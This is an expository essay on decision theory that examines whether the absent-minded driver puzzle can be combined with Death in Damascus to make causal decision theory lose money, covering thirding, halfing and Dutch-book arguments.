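# Can the absent-minded driver be combined with Death in Damascus?

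## The absent-minded driver and the question Yudkowsky asked

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Two of its puzzles are the absent-minded driver, in which a motorist cannot remember whether he has already passed a junction, and Death in Damascus, in which a traveller tries to avoid Death, who has already predicted where he will go. On 1 August 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short post on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong titled "Can we hybridize Absent-Minded Driver with Death in Damascus?" He gave no example of such a hybrid, but was looking for one in which causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, predictably loses money through forgetting alone.

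Philosophers already had puzzles in which causal reasoners end up poorer than other people. The best known of these require someone who predicts the agent's choice and arranges the payoffs accordingly, so a defender of causal reasoning can reply that the predictor is simply paying people to be irrational. That reply doesn't apply to a case where the only odd thing is a bad memory. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a companion to the post published on the mathematical explanation site Arbital, gives this as the reason the driver is worth attention, since no outsider predicts anything and the driver causes any trouble he meets.

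### Three theories of choice

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news, taking into account everything the act is evidence for.

Evidential and causal reasoners choose differently in Newcomb's problem, the first example in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence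 that it holds the million. A causal reasoner takes both, because the contents are already settled and the clear box adds $1,000 either way.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy it would judge best before observing anything. A policy gives the probability of each act in each situation the agent can tell apart. In Newcomb's problem, someone who chose a policy before the predictor made its prediction would choose to take one box. Forgetting limits which policies are available, because a policy must treat two places alike if the agent can't tell them apart.

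### The plan made at the bar

The absent-minded driver comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look identical. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth $0, and the second leads home, worth $4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth $1. He knows that when he reaches an exit he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second, and he can't leave himself a reminder.

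If he has to settle on one act, he should always continue, which gets him to the motel and $1. Always exiting gets him $0, since he never reaches the second junction. He can do better with a coin. Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction, with a fresh toss each time. He leaves at the first junction with probability 1 − p and gets nothing. He passes the first and leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and gets $4. He passes both with probability p² and gets $1. The advance value of the policy, meaning its expected payoff as calculated before the trip, is therefore

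4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of the expected payoff is 4 − 6p, which reaches zero at p = 2/3. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection gets home on 2/9 of his trips and reaches the motel on 4/9 of them, for an average of $4/3, or about $1.33. Deciding by a fair coin flip averages $1.25.

In ordinary one-person problems a coin never beats the best fixed plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, crediting Isbell with the result, that it can do so only when an agent may face the same decision point twice on one path without knowing it. The coin helps because it sometimes makes the driver do different things at two places he cannot tell apart. The formula has a squared term because the same probability p applies at both places on a single trip. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes planning for a forgetful agent, in general, as equivalent to maximising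 a polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities.

Under UDT, the driver also continues with probability 2/3. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, argued for this answer in a 2009 LessWrong post. His agent uses a model of the whole trip to find the rule with the best average outcome, and so exits on a third of its random inputs at either junction. Dai wondered why professional economists had looked for anything more complicated, when the driver could just remember the plan or recompute it at each junction. One of his guesses was that people feel the probability of being at the first junction should matter, and the simple answer doesn't use it.

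### The first causal calculation

It does matter to a causal reasoner, who decides at the junction and considers what his act will cause from there. To do this, he needs a belief about which junction he is at. Suppose he expects to continue with probability q at each junction. He then reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on a fraction q of trips. Piccione and Rubinstein take his beliefs from these long-run frequencies, so the odds of first to second are 1 : q. If q = 2/3, 300 trips would bring 300 arrivals at the first junction and 200 at the second, so he should be 3/5 sure that he is at the first.

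Philosophers call this way of forming beliefs thirding, or the self-indication assumption (SIA). It weights each possible present moment by how often the agent expects it to occur. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general formula, in which the probability of being at a given point is the chance of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to all the points that look the same to the agent. The name thirding comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory in between. On waking, a thirder gives heads a probability of one third. The rival rule, halfing, leaves the probability of each whole history unchanged on waking, so heads stays at one half.

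Now the driver considers continuing with some probability p, perhaps different from q. His present choice cannot change where he already is, so he leaves the odds at 1 : q. In the first published analysis he does assume that p will govern the rest of the trip. If he is at the first junction, p applies there and again at the second, and he expects 4p − 3p². If he is at the second he expects 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighted by the odds, his expected payoff is

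[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q).

The slope in p is (4 − 6p − 3q)/(1 + q), so the best choice is p = (4 − 3q)/6. If the driver left the bar intending to continue with probability 2/3, then 1/3 would look better when he reached a junction. If he had expected 1/3 all along, 1/2 would look better. Repeating this moves the best choice back and forth in shrinking steps toward 4/9, the only value at which p = q.

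The advance formula gives 4/9 a value of 32/27, or about $1.19. That is roughly 15 cents a trip less than the driver would get from the plan he could have made in the bar, even though he has learned nothing on the way that he did not expect to learn. This first excited Yudkowsky because CDT seemed to be doing plainly worse than a simple plan, in a story that assumed only amnesia or a shortage of storage space.

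Two of the sources swap the driver's probabilities of continuing and exiting. The driver continues with probability 4/9 and exits with probability 5/9, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper. Yudkowsky's summary has the driver continue with probability 5/9, although his own derivation a few lines later gives 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, makes the same swap in one passage and gets it right in another. The swap matters because a driver who continued with probability 5/9 would earn about $1.30 on average, less than 4 cents below the maximum.

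### Holding the other junction fixed

Yudkowsky then explains why the example fails, and credits the point to *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997). The 4/9 calculation is only half causal. In it, the driver's present choice cannot affect whether he passed a junction earlier, but it does set what he will do at the next one. Nothing in the story gives it that influence, because by the second junction he will have forgotten what he decided at the first and will decide again from scratch. If he makes the same choice both times, that is because he reasoned the same way twice, and a causal reasoner is supposed to disregard links of that kind.

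So let q stay in place at the other junction. At the first junction, continuing leads to the second, where he will exit with probability 1 − q and continue with probability q. A choice of p there is worth 4p(1 − q) + pq. At the second it is worth 4 − 3p, as before. The expected payoff becomes

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q),

with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The slope no longer contains p. If the driver expects to continue less than two times in three, the slope is positive and he should continue for certain. If he expects to continue more often than that, he should exit for certain. At q = 2/3 the slope is zero and he has no reason to change anything. That makes 2/3 a stable policy, one that CDT gives no reason to depart from on a single occasion, given that the agent expects to follow it. It is also the plan from the bar.

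The agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. If the driver could set separate probabilities, p₁ for the first junction and p₂ for the second, the trip would be worth p₁(4 − 3p₂). Raising p₁ alone changes this value at the rate 4 − 3p₂, and raising p₂ alone changes it at the rate −3p₁. At the junction, a thirder gives the second location weight q, the probability of getting there, which is the factor p₁ in the second rate. With both probabilities at q, the rates add up to 4 − 6q, the slope of the advance value. So when the planner in the bar sees nothing to gain from a small change, neither does the causal reasoner on the road.

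Piccione and Rubinstein proved more generally that in any one-person problem of this type, the best advance policy is stable in this sense if the agent forms beliefs by thirding. Cooper and colleagues take that theorem as their starting point. It works against Yudkowsky's purposes, because forgetting alone cannot make a thirding causal reasoner abandon the best plan once he expects to follow it. It still leaves some room for those purposes, because a stable policy need not be the best one. Dai listed among the drawbacks of the approach that several policies may be stable when only one is best.

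On this puzzle, EDT does worse than the corrected causal reasoning, at least when combined with thirding. An evidential reasoner treats his present choice as evidence about every junction he meets, so p and q move together even when he calculates the odds. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, finds that a value of about 0.53 looks best at the junction. Judged in advance, that policy is worth about $1.28.

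The history is slightly more complicated than Yudkowsky's post suggests. Piccione and Rubinstein had already included the corrected calculation in their original paper, where they called it the "modified multiself" approach and thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it. Aumann and his co-authors held that it was the only correct way to reason, because at one junction the driver controls only his act there. Piccione and Rubinstein thought both calculations had some intuitive appeal and neither was universally valid. In their reply they asked what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances. The question is fair for a theory of rationality in general. It has less force against CDT, because CDT by definition ignores the evidence that the driver's present choice gives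 about his later one, and Yudkowsky was asking how CDT performs by its own rules.

### If every choice looks equally good, why 2/3?

If the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3, exiting now gives him a 2/5 chance of $4, for an expected value of $1.60. Continuing now has the same expected value, as does every mixture of the two. The corrected answer is therefore awkward, because CDT gives him no reason to abandon 2/3 but also no reason to prefer it to any other probability.

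Schwarz argues in a footnote that choosing 2/3 is rational only if the driver is sure he would choose 2/3 at the other junction. But if he is sure of that, he should be indifferent between all his options, and he knows he would be just as indifferent at the other junction. Schwarz therefore questions how the driver can be sure what he would do there. Schwarz adds that the method doesn't rank the remaining options, and the driver would need a ranking if he had only a few coins, none with the right bias.

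Yudkowsky raises the worry himself and replies that some defenders of CDT have proposed a general rule that an agent should look for a policy that remains acceptable once the agent expects to follow it, and then adopt that policy. The rule predates its use for the driver, so applying it here is less ad hoc than it looks. The Arbital entry qualifies the same reply with "allegedly", which suggests that he was reporting the rule more than endorsing it.

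The reply seems adequate for what he needed. It shows that a causal reasoner can reach 2/3 by a principle that has other uses. Cooper and colleagues also use a version of CDT that looks for such self-supporting policies. But the reply does not answer Schwarz's question about where the driver's confidence in 2/3 comes from. Game theorists accept the same gap whenever an equilibrium requires a player to randomise between equally valued options.

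The method still works if exiting at the first junction also pays $1, contrary to a further objection from Schwarz, who claims that no policy then meets the conditions. With that payoff, the slope at the junction is (3 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is zero at q = 1/2, and this is also the best policy in advance.

He has a stronger case about drivers who have no coin. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, describes how such a driver keeps reversing his decision. If he decides to exit, he can infer that he is at the first junction, since otherwise he would have left the road already, and at the first junction he ought to continue. If he decides to continue, he may well be at the second, and exiting looks better. No policy is stable, although always continuing is still the best plan available in the bar. Aumann and his co-authors thought this version was of little interest. Piccione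 and Rubinstein disagreed, arguing that nobody has shown that a rational agent must have a randomising device. Cooper and colleagues concede that their version of CDT works poorly without one.

### What Yudkowsky wanted

If the driver can flip a coin, the absent-minded driver problem alone is not a problem for CDT. Yudkowsky was still interested in the rule that lets CDT handle it, which is to look for a stable policy. In Death in Damascus, which unlike the driver's problem involves a predictor, the same rule leads a causal reasoner to go to each city with probability one half. Yudkowsky argued that one can then take the agent's money by selling it a ticket that pays out only if it survives.

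He therefore asked for a hybrid problem in which someone can pump money out of a causal reasoner at the stable policy. The agent could have no impairment worse than anterograde amnesia (an inability to form new memories) or limited memory, and nobody could predict the agent or read its random numbers. He said that any problem related to the absent-minded driver in which CDT unambiguously fails under those conditions would be very valuable.

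He could see one way it might work. A forgetful agent has to hold beliefs about where it is in the story, and a clever arrangement might make those beliefs yield a false prediction at exactly the point where every option looks equally good. A seller could then offer the agent a worthless ticket. But his instinct was that the answer is no, though he had not turned it into an argument. He suspected that the money in Death in Damascus comes from Death knowing the agent's random numbers while the agent reasons as if its choice were unconnected to anything Death has done.

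## How Death in Damascus sells a causal reasoner a worthless ticket

Gibbard and Harper brought an old story into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

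To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book, which he writes weeks in advance. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man can't change the book, but he knows that Death predicts people extremely well.

### Why neither city will do

A causal reasoner treats the entry in the book as fixed and asks which city it probably names. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) gives an example in which survival is worth 10 and death 0. The man starts out 60% confident that the book says Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 6 and staying is worth 4, so he sets off for Aleppo. But setting off makes him surer that he will end up in Aleppo, and therefore surer that Death predicted this and that the book says Aleppo.

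If Death is practically never wrong, each city is worth 10 times the probability that the man will *not* go there. When he is 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 2 and Damascus 8. If he changes his mind and becomes confident that he will go to Damascus, Aleppo is worth more.

The two cities are worth the same, 5 each, only when he is equally likely to go to either. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent compares the value of each act with the average value of his current leanings, then shifts some probability toward whatever beats the average. When he is 80% likely to go to Aleppo, the average is 3.2 and Damascus beats it, so Damascus gains probability. The shifting stops at 50/50, so that is a stable policy, like the driver's 2/3, and just as awkward to justify. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* adds the worry that the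 man will want to reverse course as soon as he notices which way he is going.

### The four buttons

When the causal reasoner is 50/50 between Damascus and Aleppo, he thinks he has an even chance of surviving. In Yudkowsky's post, he can also buy a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he survives. He chooses both the city and whether to buy the ticket with a single press of one of four buttons. DN and AN send him to Damascus and Aleppo, respectively, without the ticket, and DY and AY send him to the same cities with it. He values the ticket at $5, so he expects to gain $4 by buying it, and he ends up pressing DY or AY with equal probability.

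Death has foreseen where the reasoner will go, so the reasoner dies either way and the ticket never pays. Once he has pressed the button, he can see this and will sell the ticket back for $0.01. He has then lost $0.99 on two trades he made willingly.

In Arbital's version the ticket pays $11, so the apparent gain is $4.50. Arbital also applies the example to a cruder causal reasoner, who doesn't revise his beliefs while deciding. Suppose he thought beforehand that he had only a 0.01% chance of ever going to Aleppo. When he hears Death's warning, he concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city, and he presses AY because he believes the ticket is nearly sure to pay.

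A causal reasoner will want the ticket whatever he believes about the book. His probabilities for the two possible entries add up to one, so he must think at least one city gives him a 50% chance or better of avoiding Death. He therefore expects to do better by going there with the ticket than without it.

EDT refuses the ticket because every button is evidence that he will die, and DY and AY also cost a dollar. He only has to choose the city where he would rather spend his last day. UDT refuses because a policy of buying loses a dollar whenever Death's warning is true and never gains anything. The ticket is worthless under both warning rules described below, but an updateless agent has to think harder about where to go because, as Arbital points out, the best policy depends on how Death decides whom to warn. If Death warns only those who will still die after a warning, and takes others unannounced,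 a man who always flees will die if anything fatal awaits him in either city, so he does better to stay in Damascus. If Death instead spares the people he can't truthfully warn, the best response to a warning is to go somewhere as safe as possible, perhaps near an emergency room.

Yudkowsky put this objection to James Joyce, who wrote a standard defence of CDT, at a conference in Cambridge in 2015. Arbital's account is Yudkowsky's own recollection, and according to a note, he commented it out because it would be unfair to cite it without consulting Joyce, who might also have found a further reply. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Joyce said that the agent was rational because it could not have known better when it decided, and that anyone can win bets against someone who knows less. After thinking about it, Yudkowsky answered that the agent knows in advance that it will lose money and would pay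 him $0.50 not to offer the ticket. Joyce disagreed but wanted to think further. Yudkowsky's answer has some force, because an agent who will pay to avoid a future offer seems to have the information Joyce said it lacked.

### What Death has to foresee

The ticket loses money because Death foresees the outcome of the man's randomizing. Suppose the man tosses a coin, and Death foresees that he will toss it but not how it will land. Death can then only guess, and the man survives half the time. CDT's estimate of 50% is correct, so a ticket worth $5 is a good buy at $1. EDT would buy it too.

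William Harper argued in 1986 that a causal reasoner should adopt the 50/50 policy. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018), an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, quotes his assumption that Death can predict which mixed policy the agent chooses but not the outcome of the chance device. Yudkowsky's ticket needs a more powerful Death than that.

Death's predictions don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose he correctly predicts the result of the coin with probability r. At 50/50, the causal reasoner still puts his chance of survival at one half, but his actual chance is 1 − r. He will want a $1 ticket if it pays more than $2, and he will lose money on it on average if it pays less than 1/(1 − r) dollars. A payout can meet both conditions exactly when r is above one half. Yudkowsky's ticket, which pays $10, requires r to be above 0.9, while a ticket paying $3 works if r is 0.75.

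*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses those last two numbers in a case called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. Any box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, and he loses $0.25 on average, so under EDT he should buy neither. But a causal reasoner treats yesterday's prediction as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so he must think at least one of them is 50% likely or more to contain the money. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it.

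In a second version, the seller approaches him on Monday and offers, for $0.20, not to show him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he predicts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He loses that amount for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Yudkowsky tried the same argument on Joyce. To answer the complaint that the seller knows more than the buyer, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an outside predictor fill the boxes and that the seller never look inside.

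Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer has no coin whose result the seller can't predict. With such a coin, he could pick a box at random and make $0.50 on average. They reply that a causal reasoner never strictly prefers to toss a coin, so one who settles ties alphabetically follows CDT and still loses. If he insists on tossing, the seller can watch him and empty both boxes if she sees a toss. Tossing then causes a loss, so CDT requires him to choose a box outright, which returns him to the original problem. They add that some agents can't be unpredictable, such as a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows. These cases are a serious problem for CDT as a general theory, but they don't help Yudkowsky's search, since they all rely on somebody predicting or watching the buyer.

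### What defenders of CDT can say

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed lets the man pay a small fee to have a coin decide where he goes. Death can foresee anything the man decides for himself but not how the coin lands, so tossing it raises the chance of survival from about zero to one half. CDT still never recommends paying, because choosing one of the two cities always looks at least as good as tossing the coin and costs nothing. Ahmed considers this a decisive counterexample to CDT.

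Lu agrees that CDT rejects the coin but denies that this is a mistake. The man finishes deliberating evenly balanced between the cities and certain not to pay. Harper held that he must then follow the even mixture, while Joyce held that he may pick either city. If the man can randomize in his head, he has no reason to buy a coin toss from somebody else. Lu also doubts that Death could foresee what happens next, because even a perfect simulation of the man's reasoning would only reach the same even balance. But this seems to overlook whatever in the man's brain breaks the tie. If that works deterministically, a complete enough simulation would include it. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about an atom-by-atom copy.

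Lu's other argument doesn't depend on limiting Death's powers. Imagine a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's movements, and a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The kicker should use the gadget, as CDT implies, because it spoils the goalkeeper's information. Now suppose the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget would then only give the kicker a scar, and that Ahmed's case is like this one. Lu admits that causal reasoners will do badly if the story is coherent and they can't randomize for free, but blames their situation. Someone who already rejects CDT will probably not be persuaded, since kickers who use the gadget will still score far more often.

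Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, separates two things that Death might foresee. One is the coin, and the other is whatever breaks the tie when the man's deliberation leaves him undecided. With survival worth 10, the average results look like this at first sight:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
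| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT can score 0 in the second row because it allows the man to go straight to Aleppo. CDT does worse only in the third row, which is the case Ahmed needs. Schwarz then questions whether CDT recommends indecision there. If Death foresees the tie-breaker, remaining undecided means certain death, while each city on its own still seems to offer an even chance of survival. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is every other option. Schwarz, who describes himself as a friend of CDT, suggests that the theory may give no recommendation, or may need a rule for choosing among unstable options. This would remove the 50/50 policy from Yudkowsky's example. It wouldn't obviously keep the man from wasting the dollar, because if he has to press something, he will still think a city is better with the ticket whenever he gives that city more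 than a 10% chance of being safe.

Defenders can also change the theory. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz considers another of Ahmed's cases, in which pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent can afterwards bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. Pressing and then betting loses $0.50 whatever the predictor did. But leaving the button alone is also stable and leads to a gain of $0.50, so a causal reasoner who chooses the best stable option avoids the loss. This repair works because the case has several stable options, whereas Death in Damascus has at most one.

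Caution may help the causal reasoner more. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one who holds several probability estimates at once and judges each option by the estimate least favourable to it. He takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem but declines Adversarial Offer, and the same rule would make him refuse Yudkowsky's ticket. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a risk-averse form of CDT can choose the safe option in unstable problems that include one. A seller might overcome ordinary risk aversion by offering a bigger prize, which costs her nothing if Death is never wrong.

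Losing money in one case may also be weak evidence against a theory. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a problem with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and says such a case exists for almost any pair of theories.

### Selling the bet before the decision

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, tried to generalize the ticket in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019). While choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, a causal reasoner can pay a bookie 1 unit of value to receive 3 if he survives. He expects to gain half a unit from this bet, so he takes it. Immediately after he acts, the bookie offers him half a unit if he agrees to pay 3 if he survives. He now expects to die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he loses half a unit whether or not he survives. He makes the first bet even if he foresees the second, because the bookie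 will offer the second either way.

A commenter objected that Demski's trick works against CDT in Death in Damascus but not everywhere that CDT and EDT disagree. For example, an agent may prefer a left-hand path, worth 0, to a right-hand path, worth −10, and go right only if a cosmic ray disrupts its reasoning, which costs it a further 1,000. CDT values going right at −10, while EDT values it at −1,010 because it treats going right as a sign of the ray. To profit from this disagreement with Demski's trick, the bookie has to get the agent to go right. But a bet large enough to do that gives the agent a good reason to go right, so going right no longer suggests a cosmic ray.

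Demski replied by reversing the order, so that the bookie sells the first bet before the decision, and developed this into a more careful argument in 2020. For any act the agent might perform, let C be its expected payoff under CDT and E its expected payoff under EDT. If C is larger, the bookie sells a bet that pays C minus the actual payoff if the agent performs the act, and is void otherwise. Beforehand, the agent predicts its own behaviour as it would any other event, so it values the bet at the probability of the act times (C − E). While deciding, it uses its causal expectations. If it considers performing the act, the bet seems to be worth C − C, which is zero, and if it considers doing something else, the bet is void. It will therefore sell the bet back for less than it paid. If E is larger, the bookie reverses the sign of the bet.

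In Death in Damascus, C for staying is 5, E is 0 and the probability of staying is one half, so the bet is worth 2.5 beforehand. If the man buys it for 2 and sells it back for 1 as he decides, he loses 1 whichever city he chooses, so the bookie doesn't need to know his choice in advance. If Death couldn't foresee the coin, C and E would both be 5 and the bookie would have no such bet to sell.

The argument applies only to acts that the agent thinks it might perform. A causal reasoner who is certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem assigns zero probability to taking one box, so the bet on that act is worthless to him from the start. Demski accepts this limit, but thinks that realistic agents are seldom certain what they will do. He concludes that causal and evidential expectations ought to agree about any act with a real chance of happening, not that EDT is right. A predictor is one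 way to make them disagree, but the bet does not require one.

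## Selling tickets to a driver who forgets

The most direct hybrid keeps the forgetful driver, leaves out Death, and puts a ticket seller at the junctions. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) studied a similar case in *The Forgetful Passenger*. A passenger rides in a car he doesn't control. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions, and he can't tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has passed one. At the start and at each junction the car reaches, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car gets past both junctions.

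At the start, the driver's chance of getting past both junctions is 1/4, so the ticket is worth $25 to him and he refuses it. At a junction, thirding gives him a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first, where the chance is still 1/4, and 1/3 that he is at the second, where it is 1/2. His overall chance is then 1/3, so the ticket is worth $33.33 and he buys it. Yet he knew at the start that he would reach the first junction and buy a ticket there.

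The passenger gains $5 on average, even though he predictably changes his mind without any news, which looks like something a seller could exploit. Half the time the car leaves at the first junction and he loses $30. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second and he loses $60. In the remaining quarter he holds two winning tickets and gains $140. The ticket is a bad buy at the first junction and a good one at the second, but he can't tell the junctions apart, so he buys at both or at neither. He would break even if each ticket cost $33.33.

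### A nine-cent ticket

Unlike the passenger, the driver decides where the car goes, and a large bet on the outcome would change how he drives. So suppose each ticket pays 9 cents if he exits at the second junction and gets home. Even two tickets raise the value of getting home only from $4 to $4.18. This lowers the best probability of continuing from 0.667 to about 0.657, a small enough change that we can use 2/3 throughout.

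In the bar, his chance of getting home is 2/9, so the ticket is worth 2 cents. At a junction, he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first, where his chance of getting home is 2/9, and 2/5 to being at the second, where it is 1/3. His overall chance is then 4/15, so the ticket is worth 2.4 cents.

Suppose the seller charges 2.4 cents, the most the driver will accept, at every junction the driver reaches. The driver reaches 5/3 junctions per trip on average, so the seller takes in 5/3 × 2.4 = 4 cents per trip. On 2/9 of trips the driver gets home with two tickets and the seller pays him 18 cents. That averages 2/9 × 18 = 4 cents per trip, so the seller breaks even.

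*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) contains a general proof that a causal reasoner who uses thirding maximises advance value in problems like Sleeping Beauty, where payoffs from separate awakenings add up. Thirding gives each possible present moment the same weight as the advance calculation does. Once the driving policy is fixed, ticket payoffs also add up, because each ticket adds its own gain or loss to the total. The payoff from driving doesn't divide this way, because getting home takes one act at the first junction and a different one at the second.

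A seller who appears only at the first junction can sell the driver a ticket for 2.4 cents when it is worth 2 cents there, making 0.4 cents a trip. He could make more from the passenger by buying a $100 ticket from him at the start for $26 and selling him an identical one at the first junction for $33. The passenger likes both trades and loses $7 wherever the car goes. But the seller has to know which junction they are at, and the passenger doesn't know this. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. He adds that an agent who knows how the offers work can learn from them. If the driver knows that the seller only ever stands at the first junction, he will value the ticket there at 2 cents. A fair test needs a seller who could make every offer even if he had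 the same amnesia as the driver.

### What halfing changes

CDT specifies how an agent should act on his beliefs about where he is, but not how he should form them. The results change if he forms them by halfing instead of thirding.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, with the first waking on Monday and the second, if the coin lands tails, on Tuesday. Christopher Hitchcock, in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004), devised a bet to offer her on Sunday and another to offer each time she wakes:

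| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before sleep | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers all these bets fair, and small changes to the payoffs make them look attractive. In Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, the Sunday bet pays −12 on heads and +13 on tails, and the waking bet pays +11 on heads and −10 on tails. The causal halfer accepts them all and loses 1 on heads or 7 on tails. A causal thirder, who thinks tails is twice as likely as heads when she wakes, turns down the waking bet. The bookie could sleep and forget along with Beauty and still offer the same bets.

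The passenger is vulnerable in the same way. If he uses halfing, he still values the $100 ticket at $25 when he reaches a junction, so he will sell one for $30 at each. He loses an average of $5 a trip, the same amount he gained as a thirder by buying at that price. A side bet at the start can make the loss certain. It costs him $35 if the car leaves at the first junction and $65 if it leaves at the second, and it pays him $135 if the car gets past both. The bet is fair at the odds that hold at the start, and with it he loses $5 overall on every route.

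A causal reasoner here loses money for certain, even though amnesia is the only impairment and nobody predicts anything. This isn't quite the example Yudkowsky asked for, because he wanted CDT to fail unambiguously, and a defender can keep CDT and give up halfing. That response is reasonable if thirding has independent support. Ackermans (2026) offers some in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, with an argument in which Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Learning that someone has woken her today then lowers this probability, by principles that followers of David Lewis's version of halfing accept. However, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and rejects CDT for this problem instead.

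Schwarz keeps both and accepts the loss. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he sets up similar bets that cost Beauty $5 however the coin lands. When she is awake, she controls only the bet in front of her. If she will accept on any other waking, her expected total is −$5 if she accepts now and −$15 if she refuses. If she won't, the figures are $15 and $5. Accepting is $10 better either way. Schwarz holds that this is really a Newcomb problem, like a prisoner's dilemma against a clone, with her other waking self as the clone. In his view, evidential reasoners do better only because their partners are also evidential reasoners. This defence is consistent, but it seems weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because the bookie offers everyone the same bets and Beauty's partner is Beauty herself.

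Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, think that Beauty can believe heads has probability 1/2 and still refuse the waking bet. They imagine someone who receives two offers of an even-money bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and the other is a hallucination. The person should refuse, because a quarter of the time the offer is a hallucination, and those are always bets she would have won. Bradley and Leitgeb say that Beauty's case is the same, with sleep in place of the hallucination. But the hallucinating person has to allow that the present offer may be unreal, whereas Beauty knows that she is awake. If Beauty rules out the quarter in which the offer is unreal and rescales the other three, heads gets 1/3, which is the thirder's answer. If she keeps heads at 1/2, all of that probability goes to a real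 bet that she wins, and under CDT she should accept.

### The halfing driver

A driver who uses halfing has trouble even before anyone offers him a ticket. Schwarz simplifies the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 for anything else, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin at each junction, which gives a 1/4 chance of success. At a junction, a halfer who expects to follow this plan is 3/4 sure that he is at the first. If he is, and he now continues without tossing, he has a 1/2 chance of exiting at the second. Continuing therefore seems to give him a 3/8 chance of getting home, against 1/4 for tossing the coin. (Schwarz's general formula gives 3/8, but his post prints 1/2 because it leaves in a term that should vanish when the driver never exits.) But once he expects always to continue, exiting looks better.

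Under Schwarz's formula, either continuing for certain or exiting for certain always beats every coin. The driver's preference between the two switches when he expects to continue with probability 0.586. At that point each seems to give him a 29% chance of getting home, while the coin he expects to use gives only 24%. No policy is stable. The same happens with the original payoffs, which Schwarz uses in a draft from the same year. A halfer who expects to continue with probability 2/3 values that policy at $1.33 and continuing for certain at $1.67.

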